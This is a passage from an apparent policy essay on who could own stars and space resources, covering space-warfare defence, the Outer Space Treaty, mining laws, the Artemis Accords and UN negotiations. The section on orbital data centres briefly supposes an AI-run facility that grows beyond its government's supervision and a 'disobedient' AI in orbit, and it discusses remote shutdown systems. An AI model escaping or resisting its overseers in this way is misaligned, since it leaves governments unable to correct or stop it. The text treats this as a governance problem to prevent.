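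For almost everything within reach, how much energy a group has once its technology has matured matters more than when it first launches. An agreement that only banned early launches would therefore leave the strongest power in the solar system with most of its advantage.

### Holding a star against later arrivals

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, argues that if star systems stay much easier to defend than to conquer once technology has stopped advancing, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The owners might sell or give away some of them, but a group that began with none would have little to offer in exchange, so the first allocation would shape all later trades. This would hold whether the stars went to the first arrivals, to the highest bidders or according to some agreed rule.

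Distance helps defenders. An analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion fleet must carry the fuel it needs to slow down. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would have to launch about 670 tonnes for every tonne that arrived. Defenders could use the resources already around their star.

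Unlike a settlement probe, a missile does not need to slow down at its destination. One kilogram at 99% of light speed carries the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice that of the largest nuclear test, so any settlement probe that failed to stop would be a formidable weapon. Warning times would also be short. A missile launched from ten light-years away at that speed would arrive 37 days after the light from its launch, and at 99.9% of light speed the gap would be under four days.

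A laser gives no warning, because no light from the attack can reach the target before the beam does. But as 80,000 Hours explains, a beam cannot change course, so a target that moves unpredictably can dodge it. An attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Dodging works between neighbouring stars too. An attacker ten light-years away has to predict where a target will be twenty years after the latest image of it. A habitat that had changed its speed by one metre per second could by then be some 600,000 kilometres from the expected place.

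Stone adds that defenders could surround their system with debris that absorbed the first shots and warned of the rest. They could also rebuild. An attacker a hundred light-years away would wait a century after the strike to learn whether it had worked, and would have to use far more force than seemed necessary. But planets cannot dodge, and perhaps the largest and most efficient structures cannot either. Stone thinks attackers would have the advantage against living people, because they could spread radiation over a wide area, but not against an AI that ran a star's collectors.

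Most of these defences take time to build. Stone expects a new settlement to spend about 20 years without a swarm, and thinks attackers would do well in that period. The first settler would probably have only a few years' lead. As in the solar system, if equipment doubles every seven months, a settler that lands a year early is only 3.3 times as large as the next arrival. Reaching a star first might therefore lead to a fight over it rather than secure ownership.

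For a developed system, Stone puts the balance between attack and defence at 1:5, or perhaps as high as 1:20. At 1:5, a defender could use a fifth of its star's output to hold off an attacker using the whole output of a similar star. This is his personal judgement, made without a model. Even if he is right, a system that spent everything on defence would fall to an attacker using the output of more than five such stars, and the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. A ratio of 1:5 would keep the peace among equals, but it would not protect a small owner from a large one unless neighbours helped or attacks weakened greatly with distance. For MacAskill's argument to cover small owners, defence would need a much larger advantage.

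Sandberg treats claims as safe for another reason. A civilisation that could turn matter into energy could destroy its resources before an invader took them, and the invader would have spent resources on the journey and gained nothing. His model assumes this, and he notes that the assumption fails if the invader wants something other than resources. The threat might also be hard to believe, since a defender who could keep something by surrendering would be worse off carrying it out. Programming machines to carry it out automatically would make it more credible.

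Beren Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* considers a universe that is already fully settled. Millidge, who is not a physicist, warns that its specifics could easily be wrong. The same caution applies to the whole debate, because a civilisation able to fight wars in space might have weapons nobody has thought of.

Strong defences would also protect owners who did terrible things. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says that if the owners of a settled system began to create suffering on a vast scale, everyone else might be unable to stop them. It proposes sending an enforcing AI with each probe.

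### Burning the cosmic commons

A free race might also determine what kind of settler reached the stars in the first place. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Settlers differ in their values, act independently and keep expanding long enough for selection to favour some of them over others. In simplified form, each colony founds

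G = R / (C × A)

new colonies, where R is the resources it gathers before launching, C is the cost of a probe and A is the number of probes that must set out for one to survive.

Suppose a colony can build a million probes and one in a thousand survives, so it founds a thousand colonies. Its neighbours can get ahead of it by giving up some of that growth. They can launch sooner, which lowers R, or build faster probes, which raises C and usually A. Their numbers still grow as long as each of their colonies founds more than one other. Others can overtake them in the same way, until G falls to 1. At that point a colony on the frontier puts everything it has into probes, and on average one of them succeeds.

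Hanson compares interstellar settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who stop to build something lasting fall behind, and others take the stars ahead of them. The first wave therefore leaves resources that take too long to exploit, which a slower wave could use later. In two of the cases Hanson analyses, however, selection favours settlers who wait to leave the solar system until growth at home has slowed.

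Selection needs many generations, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan of launching at every galaxy at once allows only two or three. Carl Shulman gave another reply on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined a race between Locusts, who care only about expanding, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand just as hard and start creating those lives once there is nothing left to win. Carrying the extra instructions might slow their probes by one part in a trillion, so they would arrive less than four days late after ten billion light-years. In an infinite universe, even that small delay would eventually make them lose almost everything, but the expansion of space limits how far the race can go.

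One reader objected that this plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control, though it may be easier to program a probe to be patient than to find a patient person. Another pointed out that defence must also take few resources. If settlers had to use everything they owned to hold their stars, they would have nothing left for happy lives. Defence dominance would therefore help Shulman's patient settlers, but it would also make the first allocation harder to correct.

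Sandberg doubts that reaching higher speeds would use up many resources. The volume of space from which racers must gather energy grows roughly in proportion to γ, so its radius grows only with the cube root. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million would multiply the radius by 464. Rivals who had both reached the highest practical speed might still launch extra probes to improve their odds of arriving first, and that could use up any amount of material. But two rivals in one solar system could use up at most that system, which is tiny compared with the galaxies they are racing for. Losses would be large only if the race continued from each newly settled star. Forethought also considers the size of the waste unclear.

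An unregulated race could still do harm. Sandberg warns that settlers lose the ability to coordinate as they move apart, so they need good ground rules before they lose contact. He cites an estimate that resources could be worth 10³⁰ times more if settlers waited to use them, because a colder universe will allow far more computation. Hanson (2008) likewise wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era, and his model describes what might happen without that coordination.

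### Whether the settlers' values would last

Even if borders were stable, the owners' values might change. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how AI could keep values steady. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted from its goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. People might also preserve their values by living indefinitely, designing their successors' preferences or making their own convictions unshakeable. Shulman adds that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so digital instructions would mutate far less than genes do.

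Error correction preserves the text of an instruction but does not determine how an AI will apply it in circumstances its makers never imagined. Settlers may also not want to keep their values fixed. Forethought expects cultures in different star systems to drift apart slowly, and says it is statistically inevitable that some will go badly wrong. If each of a billion systems had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand would. The chances would not be independent if every system ran copies of the same AI, since the copies might all stay sound or all have the same flaw.

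Ownership of the stars could therefore be locked in before anyone had decided how to use them. MacAskill and Shulman describe probes that could receive instructions after launch. A replicator might build radio telescopes on arrival, secure the system and wait for instructions sent at the speed of light. The launch would then determine whose instructions the machines followed, perhaps long before those people had decided what to ask for. This would work less well for the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space will eventually carry them beyond the reach of any new signal.

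## What space law says about taking resources

The main law on taking resources in space is the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature in January 1967. More than 110 states have joined it, including every major space power. Its negotiators wanted to keep the Cold War from becoming a contest for territory on the Moon, and none of its seventeen articles mentions mining.

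### The treaty's main articles

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every state the freedom to explore and use outer space on a basis of equality, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Exploration and use must also be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development, but the article contains no formula for sharing. A 1996 UN General Assembly declaration on this duty leaves states free to decide how they cooperate (United Nations, 2002). A mining state can therefore argue that it meets the duty by sharing data or selling useful services, while poorer states tend to read Article I as promising more.

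Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, known as the non-appropriation principle, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The article sets no limit on distance, so it also covers other stars.

Article VI largely extends Article II's ban on "national" appropriation to private claims, because it makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. Gregory Nemitz, an American who had registered a claim to the asteroid Eros, tested this by sending NASA a $20 parking bill after one of its spacecraft landed there in 2001. The State Department replied that Article II rules out private ownership of an asteroid, and American courts dismissed his lawsuit because he could not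 show that he owned Eros.

The Outer Space Treaty treats equipment differently from land. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects on its registry, and their owners keep title to them wherever they are. Nobody else may remove a working mine or solar collector, so its owner can hold a site in practice without claiming it.

Article IX limits how far that can go by requiring states to act with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other parties. A state that has reason to think its plans could cause harmful interference with other parties' activities must consult them before it proceeds, and a state that fears interference can ask for consultations. Neither rule lets a state veto another's plans. The duty to consult covers only interference with activities, so a country with nothing in space yet can hardly use it to keep a site open for later.

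Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave a year after giving notice. Leaving might not free a state from Article II's ban on national appropriation, since many lawyers think the ban has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to a treaty. But the treaty created no court, and a state that rejected this view would mostly face protests and whatever penalties other governments chose to impose.

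### Who owns what a miner digs up

Suppose a company digs a tonne of ore out of an asteroid and brings it home. Article II clearly stops the company's government from claiming the asteroid, but there is a dispute over whether the company can own the ore.

Those who think the company can own it usually compare mining to fishing. Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, no state could claim any part of the open ocean, but ships from every state could fish there, and crews owned their catch. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that states banned appropriation to prevent conflicts over territory, and that the ban does not cover exploiting non-living resources such as water and minerals. Supporters also cite Article I, which protects "use" as well as exploration, since consuming a material is an ordinary way to use it.

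Their opponents reply that a celestial body is only the material it is made of, so a company that removed all of a small asteroid would leave nothing for Article II to protect. They add that the phrase "by means of use or occupation" would be odd if use could never amount to appropriation. Supporters read the same phrase as a list of the ways colonial powers acquired land. On that reading, a state may mine a crater for fifty years, but the mining does not entitle it to claim the crater.

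The fishing comparison has weaknesses. Unlike fish, ore does not replenish itself, and a mine may occupy the same ground for decades, while a trawler moves on. The 1958 convention also listed fishing among the freedoms of the high seas, but the Outer Space Treaty has no such list. States later agreed on a very different system for minerals on the deep seabed.

Both sides appeal to the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention dates from 1969, two years after the Outer Space Treaty, but governments and courts treat these rules as customary law. Under Article 31, interpreters must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement.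 Under Article 32, they may consult the negotiating record to confirm a meaning, or to find one if the text remains ambiguous.

The ordinary meaning of "appropriation" does not settle the dispute, since the word can mean taking territory or simply taking something for oneself. The treaty's purpose does not settle it either, because the aim of preventing a scramble for land favours the narrower meaning, while the aim of benefiting all countries favours the broader one.

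Later practice helps the supporters more. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and Soviet probes returned about 300 grams. Both governments treated the material as their own, and in 1993 a collector bought some of the Soviet material at auction in New York. Other states did not object. This makes it hard to argue that nobody can ever own a piece of the Moon. It is much weaker evidence that industrial mining is allowed, because a state can accept scientific sampling without accepting the removal of a whole deposit.

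The negotiating record favors the opposite reading, though not decisively. In 1966 Belgium's delegate noted that several delegations understood non-appropriation to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty, and that nobody seemed to have contradicted them. He did not say whether he meant title only to the ground or also to anything removed from it.

The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts. Still, the case for allowing some extraction is stronger than the case for banning all of it. The case for extraction weakens as the amount extracted grows, and it is weakest where a miner would use up an entire celestial body or shut others out of the only good site.

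### The Moon Agreement

States tried to settle the question in the 1979 Moon Agreement. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". The parties also agree to set up an international regime to govern exploitation of the resources once this "is about to become feasible". The regime is supposed to develop the resources in a safe and orderly way, manage them rationally, expand opportunities to use them and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.

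The Moon Agreement's rules for the Moon also apply to the other celestial bodies of the solar system, but not to other stars. Article 6 of the agreement lets parties collect samples for science and use reasonable quantities of lunar material to support their missions.

Both sides of the extraction dispute cite the 1979 Moon Agreement. Supporters of extraction argue that a new rule on owning resources would hardly have been needed if the Outer Space Treaty had already banned such ownership. They also argue that the words "in place" suggest someone could own a resource after removing it. Opponents of unregulated mining reply that the agreement made such ownership subject to an international regime, which nobody has yet created.

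Few states joined the Moon Agreement, however. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against ratification, partly because it feared that the promised regime would discourage investment long before the regime was set up. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, six months after it signed the American-led Artemis Accords, and its departure a year later reduced the number of parties from eighteen to seventeen. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the Accords without leaving the agreement, so the two are not obviously incompatible. But the agreement's seventeen parties cannot decide what the Outer Space Treaty means for the hundred or so other states that belong to it.

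### What national laws grant

Mining companies and their investors want legal certainty, and several governments decided to offer it without waiting for a new treaty.

| Law | Who benefits | What the law grants |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | US citizens and companies engaged in commercial recovery | The right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" resources they have obtained |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Companies based in Luxembourg with a ministerial authorisation | Recognition that space resources can become property |
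| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Holders of a permit | Permission to acquire, trade, transport and store resources, on terms the cabinet sets |
| Japan, 2021 | Holders of a licence with an approved plan | Ownership of resources extracted under the plan, once the holder possesses them with the intention of owning them |

The American act covers non-living resources, including water and minerals, and applies only as far as the country's international obligations allow. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty, exclusive rights or ownership over any celestial body. Luxembourg designed its law largely to attract foreign investors, who can use it if they set up a company there. Japan issued its first licence in 2022 to ispace, which planned to sell NASA a little lunar soil for $5,000, but its lander crashed in April 2023.

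A government cannot give away an asteroid it does not own, so critics question how it can give away the ore. Supporters reply that a country's courts can recognise a fishing crew's title to its catch even though the country does not own the ocean. Either way, these laws mainly settle what a company can prove in its home courts. A foreign government that thinks extraction breaches Article II could refuse to recognise the company's title.

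The laws also do little to protect a company that has found a deposit but not yet dug it up, since a foreign rival could land beside the deposit and start digging. American oil law once had the same problem. Whoever pumped oil from a shared field owned it, so neighbours raced to drain the field. When extraction gives ownership but discovery does not, whoever can extract fastest gets the largest share.

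Brian Israel's *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* finds the 2015 act more noteworthy as a sign of change in who makes space law and how than for its substance. More governments have legislated since. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* counts Italy's general space law, passed in June 2025, among a new generation of rules driven by private companies and the pursuit of resources.

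### The Artemis Accords

The United States and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for civil space exploration, in October 2020. The Accords are political commitments and are not legally binding. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026).

In section 10, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. They thus reject the view that all extraction is unlawful, but the word "inherently" leaves open whether some extraction might be, for instance because it exhausts a celestial body or keeps everyone else away. They also agree that extraction, and contracts about it, should comply with the Outer Space Treaty.

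Section 11 covers safety zones, which are areas where one operator's normal work, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference with someone else. The operator announces the zone and explains what it is doing there, and other signatories coordinate with it before they enter. The zone's size should be based on science and engineering, reflect the actual hazard and change as the work changes. The zone should end when the operation does. Signatories also commit to respecting free access under Article I.

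These safety zones are useful on the Moon because a landing rocket's engine can blast dust and stones a long way. But a series of temporary zones could work like a permanent claim. The areas near the Moon's south pole that have both long periods of sunlight and nearby ice are small, and a base that operated in one for thirty years could keep its zone for that whole time. The Accords give the base's operator no right to exclude anybody, but a newcomer would negotiate from a weaker position because the first operator's equipment would already be there and Article IX would protect its activities.

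Seventy-seven signatures also have some weight under the Vienna Convention. If every party to the Outer Space Treaty acted as though extraction were lawful, that practice could settle the treaty's meaning, and even a party's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a reaction. States that disagree therefore have a reason to keep objecting, even if they can't stop the mining.

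### Russia, China and the developing states

Russia has objected most openly. When an American executive order endorsed commercial mining in April 2020, a deputy head of the Russian space agency called the order an attempt to expropriate outer space. Russia wants states to decide these matters together, and its objection to unilateral laws does not commit it to a ban on mining under agreed rules.

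China's position is less clear. It has not signed the Accords and criticises American dominance in space, but it is planning a lunar research station with Russia, where it wants to test ways of using lunar soil. Those plans give it little reason to support a rule against using lunar material. Su, who reads Article II as permitting extraction, teaches at Wuhan University, but his argument does not represent the government's position.

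Developing states care most about how much practical effect the words "benefit" and "equality" in Article I of the Outer Space Treaty will have. Signing the Artemis Accords does not require them to abandon the principle of non-appropriation, because section 10 concerns only what that principle covers.

The disagreement resurfaced at the full UN space committee in June 2025. The American National Space Society (NSS, 2025) reported that some member states called national mining laws incompatible with Article II, while others defended them as lawful and necessary for innovation.

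### The UN working group

States might settle the matter in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. In 2021 the committee asked a working group to study the law on space resources and draft principles. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs publishes the group's mandate and five-year plan in *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. By the end of the plan in 2027, the group is supposed to finish a set of "initial recommended principles" for the committee to adopt by consensus. The General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution. The group must also suggest further work, which could include more detailed rules and arrangements for sharing benefits.

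The group's vice-chair wrote the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) that March, and revised versions followed in July, October and December. UNOOSA's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* separated the concepts on which the group had a general common understanding from extra wording proposed by individual members. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) describes broad agreement on the relevance of the Outer Space Treaty, non-appropriation, peaceful use and benefit-sharing, but significant differences over what counts as a "space resource", and potentially even as "science".

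The definitions affect who would have to follow the principles. If collecting rock for research does not count as a resource activity, a state could extract a lot of material without following them by calling the work research.

The hardest question is still how Article II applies to extraction. Principle 2(E), a possible addition in the October 2025 draft, would have repeated the Artemis Accords' position that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists it among four proposed principles that still lacked a common understanding. The draft put square brackets around two phrases in 2(E) to show that states had not accepted them. One would have made 2(E) subject to other principles, and the other would have extended it to cover using resources as well as extracting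 them.

By contrast, the draft preamble of May 2025, which UNOOSA published with tracked changes, included a clause describing space resources as "an integral part of outer space". Article II bans the appropriation of outer space, so a state that accepted the clause would find it harder to argue that the ban does not cover the resources. This clause was also in brackets.

States have also proposed different approaches to extraction quotas, environmental protection, safety zones, a special international body and benefit sharing. A quota or a new body would come closest to what supporters of early limits want, because either could restrict how much a fast-moving state took. Principle 2(E) alone would mostly help states that are ready to mine.

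The principles will not be binding, but they could still affect how a binding treaty is interpreted, because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning. If the committee and the General Assembly adopted Principle 2(E) without objection, supporters of mining would cite it as such an agreement. Another bracketed clause in the 2025 preamble might prevent this. It records an understanding that the principles create no legal rights or obligations and are not intended to affect those that states already have. A government that wanted the resolution to settle the extraction dispute would try to remove that clause.

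The group's chair, the Australian lawyer Steven Freeland, reported on its progress in April 2026. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a machine transcript, records that the members had agreed to go through the preamble, definitions and principles in order. They would hold up to six more meetings before the next annual session, aiming for consensus by 2027. Freeland published a consolidated draft in September. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, explains that the draft selects, combines or removes many of the earlier alternatives. Ünüvar thinks the principles may well form the basis of international law on space resources, though member states can still change them. The first of the planned meetings took place on 24 September, and the subcommittee's next session is due in April 2027.

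Consensus means that a single objection can block a text. The committee has 110 members, and 84 states attended its main session in June 2026. If each of those 84 independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that nobody objected would be 43%. Delegations bargain and follow their allies, so the true odds could be better or worse, but the calculation shows why drafters are tempted to write principles vague enough for everyone to accept.

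Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, writes that the committee failed to adopt its own report at its June session, which left it without an agreed agenda or timetable for 2027. Delegates also disagreed over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February in favour of "countries in special situations", while China and several other delegations wanted to keep it. Any rule that gave developing countries a larger share of the benefits would need some way to identify them. A shortage of UN funds had also shortened the session by a day and pushed much of the negotiating into informal meetings held only in English. The committee asked Italy, its chair, to seek agreement on the 2027 timetable in time for the General Assembly in October.

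### Prospects for a treaty in 2027

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued for acting early partly because they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. The two things due that year, neither of them a treaty, are the set of recommended principles and UNISPACE IV, a proposed UN conference that would mark the Outer Space Treaty's sixtieth anniversary.

UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, a draft from May 2025, proposes a special session of the committee in July 2027, lasting up to ten days and open to all UN members. Its list of possible topics includes space resources, space traffic, debris and the coordination of lunar activities. Many states supported holding the conference in 2027, and Austria offered a significant contribution towards the cost. However, Martinez reports that the June 2026 session reached no consensus on the conference and that the budget still had a gap.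 The earlier UNISPACE conferences, in 1968, 1982 and 1999, produced recommendations and declarations.

A major new treaty on space resources in 2027 is very unlikely. States would need to agree on a text within months, and the working group is not negotiating one. Its mandate allows it to recommend binding rules as a later step, but the committee has not produced a treaty since the Moon Agreement in 1979.

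Non-binding principles have led to a treaty before. The General Assembly adopted a declaration on outer space in December 1963, and much of it reappeared in the Outer Space Treaty just over three years later. If a vote succeeded in late 2027 and a treaty took equally long to follow, it would arrive around the start of 2031. But in the 1960s the two leading space powers both wanted a binding agreement. In 2020 an American executive order rejected the Moon Agreement and denied that space is a global commons, and the United States has since gathered 76 other signatures for an approach that needs no new treaty.

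## How the law would cope with fast, AI-driven expansion

If the next binding treaty is years away, the first large industries in space will develop under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and whatever licences national governments issue. The wording of that law could let someone do serious damage without clearly breaking a rule. Better drafting would fix that, but it wouldn't directly help if a rule were clear and nobody was able or willing to enforce it in time.

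Rapid expansion makes both problems worse. The UN working group on space resources has five years to produce non-binding principles. An industry that doubled every seven months would grow about 380-fold in that time.

### Data centres in orbit

Governments already face a small version of the problem. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to a million satellites carrying solar-powered AI computers. A public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes the company describing the plan as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

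The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to 1 million orbital data centers on 25 November, though EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) reports that it deferred part of the application. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have one unit in orbit by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all by November 2040. The company has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today.

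Other companies have similar plans. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, reports that the startup Starcloud is running an advanced Nvidia chip in orbit and plans 88,000 satellites with 20 gigawatts of computing. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and said it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), Chinese state media have described plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

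None of this comes close to a Dyson swarm. Starcloud's plan works out to about 227 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites of that size would use a little over 1% as much power as humanity does now, and that power would have to double about fifty times to match the Sun's output. The satellites would also depend on Earth for every part.

### A mine that uses up an asteroid

Suppose a company lands a 100-tonne mine on an asteroid the size of Bennu, which is about half a kilometre across and has a mass of some 73 million tonnes. The mine builds copies of itself from the rock, and the mines' total mass doubles every seven months. They would use up the asteroid in a little over eleven years, but about 90% of it would remain two years before the end.

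States disagree about whether extraction counts as appropriation under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, and even those that allow mining have not said whether using up an entire asteroid would count. No rule limits the total a company may take. If using up one small asteroid is lawful, the treaty sets no limit on how many more can be used up.

A state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has launched and registered, and the 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state liable for damage they cause. These rules may not cover copies that machines build in space, since arguably no one has launched a machine built on an asteroid from local iron. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty closes much of this gap because it makes a company's home state responsible for the company's activities in space, whatever machines it uses.

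The home state is also the only government well placed to act in time. Before launch, it could cap the number of copies or require a reliable way to stop them. In the United States, it was long unclear which agency would do this. The 2015 mining act did not set up a licensing system for mines, and the White House acknowledged a year later that existing procedures did not suit these new activities. Other governments could object once they noticed the mine growing. If they waited until it had used a tenth of the asteroid, they would have about two years before the rest was gone, or a little over three months if the mine doubled monthly.

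### Collectors that fill the best orbits

A company could also occupy most of the useful space around the Sun without claiming to own any of it. SpaceX's competitors have raised a similar worry about orbits around Earth. In reply, SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it wanted no exclusive use of any orbit. It said its million satellites would take up 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres above the ground.

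That figure counts only a tube one kilometre wide around each of the 1,544 orbital planes in the company's sample layout. The altitude bands that contain those planes make up about 7% of the same space. Some orbits are also worth much more than others. About half of the satellites would fly in 44 near-polar planes, where a satellite can stay in almost constant sunlight, spaced roughly four kilometres apart within each plane. Rivals could still use nearby orbits, but they would have to plan around the half a million satellites already there.

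Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out appropriation by "use or occupation". That might cover filling an orbit with satellites, but the article sets no threshold for how crowded the orbit has to be. Blue Origin, a rival launch company, asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gave no rights to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a truism and complained that no other company's licence would include it.

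States have argued about scarce orbits before. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays over the same point on the equator. The countries argued that the orbit depends on Earth's gravity and that the Outer Space Treaty does not define where outer space begins. The space powers rejected the claim, and it did not change who used the orbit.

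The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, mostly gives priority to whoever files first. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for sixteen geostationary positions and later rented some out. Equatorial states had failed to win sovereignty over the geostationary orbit, but in 1988 an ITU conference responded to poorer countries' complaints by guaranteeing every member, including latecomers, one position for certain services.

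To keep its claim to a frequency, an operator that files early must still begin using it, normally within seven years. Since 2019, large constellations have also had to deploy 10% of their satellites within nine years, half within twelve and all within fourteen. SpaceX's new deadlines follow the same steps. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Amazon was about to miss an American deadline to deploy 1,616 satellites, the FCC gave it more time but took away its spectrum priority until March 2028. Such rules deter hoarding, but they favour whoever builds fastest, so they would do little to restrain an actor whose factories doubled every few months.

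The ITU's rules might not even apply, because the ITU regulates radio and SpaceX plans to connect its data centres almost entirely by laser. A swarm around the Sun that also used lasers would need few filings with anybody. Its home government could limit it through launch licences, while other states could ask for consultations but not veto the project. The problem is mainly how the rules are worded, since even a regulator willing to act would have no agreed limit to apply.

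### A facility that its government cannot supervise

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) points out that the meaning of continuing supervision is unclear for long missions, especially if a company uses technology that few governments have. The FCC will require SpaceX to report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and removed. An AI-run facility that doubled its equipment every month would grow 64-fold between reports on that schedule.

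The state would remain responsible even if it lost control of an AI system. The treaty does not treat the system as a separate party, so the government could not escape blame by saying that the machine had made the decision. The wording therefore covers this case fairly well, but the responsible government might be unable to do anything about it.

Leicht argues that governments would have fewer ways to control data centres in orbit than on Earth. On Earth, a county can refuse a permit, a utility can cut the power and a government can send in troops. A government trying to stop a disobedient company or AI in orbit would have few options between going to court and shooting down the satellites. Leicht wants a remote shutdown system in place before large numbers of satellites are launched, perhaps one that triggers automatically when contact is lost. He concedes that such a system would give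 a lot of power to whoever controlled it.

He also expects control to shift within and between governments. States and counties would lose the influence they now have from hosting data centres. Control would pass to a few launch sites, the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches. One of those sites is Starbase, the Texas company town whose mayor is a SpaceX executive. Countries without launch sites would have less influence unless they made something the industry needed, such as chips or solar panels. Leicht acknowledges that all this assumes companies solve the remaining problems with launch costs, cooling, networking and repairs.

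Launch sites give governments leverage over facilities in space because chips wear out and their owners have to launch replacements. A facility that made its own parts would no longer need those launches, and governments could then do little short of attacking it. Leicht thinks an attack would be possible near Earth, where satellites cannot hide or take shelter. It would be harder in the asteroid belt, which is months or years away.

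### A probe that settles another star

Haqq-Misra finds that the main rules of the Outer Space Treaty apply in other star systems, although its drafters were not thinking about them. No state could claim a planet at Alpha Centauri by landing on it first. However, the launching state would keep jurisdiction over its probe, and he thinks the probe could use local materials. A self-copying probe could therefore spread through a whole star system without its owner claiming to own any of it.

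The 1979 Moon Agreement covers only the solar system, so even its seventeen parties have made no promise to share what they find elsewhere. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states check on one another by visiting installations on celestial bodies, but they could hardly send inspectors to another star. Even a radio message to the nearest star and its reply would take more than eight years.

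The launching state could act before launch, and perhaps briefly afterwards, until the probe was too fast to catch. The treaty also assigns every duty to a state, and the probe might outlast the state that launched it.

Haqq-Misra proposes a three-part test for comparing ideas about how to govern interstellar missions. The first criterion is whether an idea fits the Outer Space Treaty. The second is whether states are likely to accept it, judging by history. He expects major space powers to resist new international bodies with authority over them, refuse compulsory sharing and stay out of new space treaties. The third is whether the idea is technically possible, could develop from present politics and could last.

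A world authority that managed other stars would do badly at dividing their resources. An agreement among the few states able to launch probes would do better because it would not need a new authority, but it would still have to overcome those states' reluctance to sign treaties. Haqq-Misra calls his expectations a working hypothesis. They come largely from disputes over resources that states hoped to use fairly soon, so they may be too pessimistic about stars that no living politician expects to reach.

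### A leading state that leaves the treaty

Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice without giving a reason, though the ban on appropriation might still bind it as customary law. No state has left.

During the one-year notice period, the departing state would still be bound, and others could prepare sanctions, offer it a deal or speed up their own programmes. The year would help them much less if the departing state's industry doubled every month than if it doubled every few years.

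Leaving would also be an odd choice. Haqq-Misra says a state bound by a treaty could instead comply with it or ignore it. A state could also stay in and read the rules generously, as the United States has done with mining. It would then keep the treaty's protection for its own equipment and avoid giving other states a year's warning. A formal exit is therefore probably the least likely of the five cases and the easiest for other states to recognise. If they did not respond, the failure would be one of enforcement.

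### Whether governments would restrain their own companies

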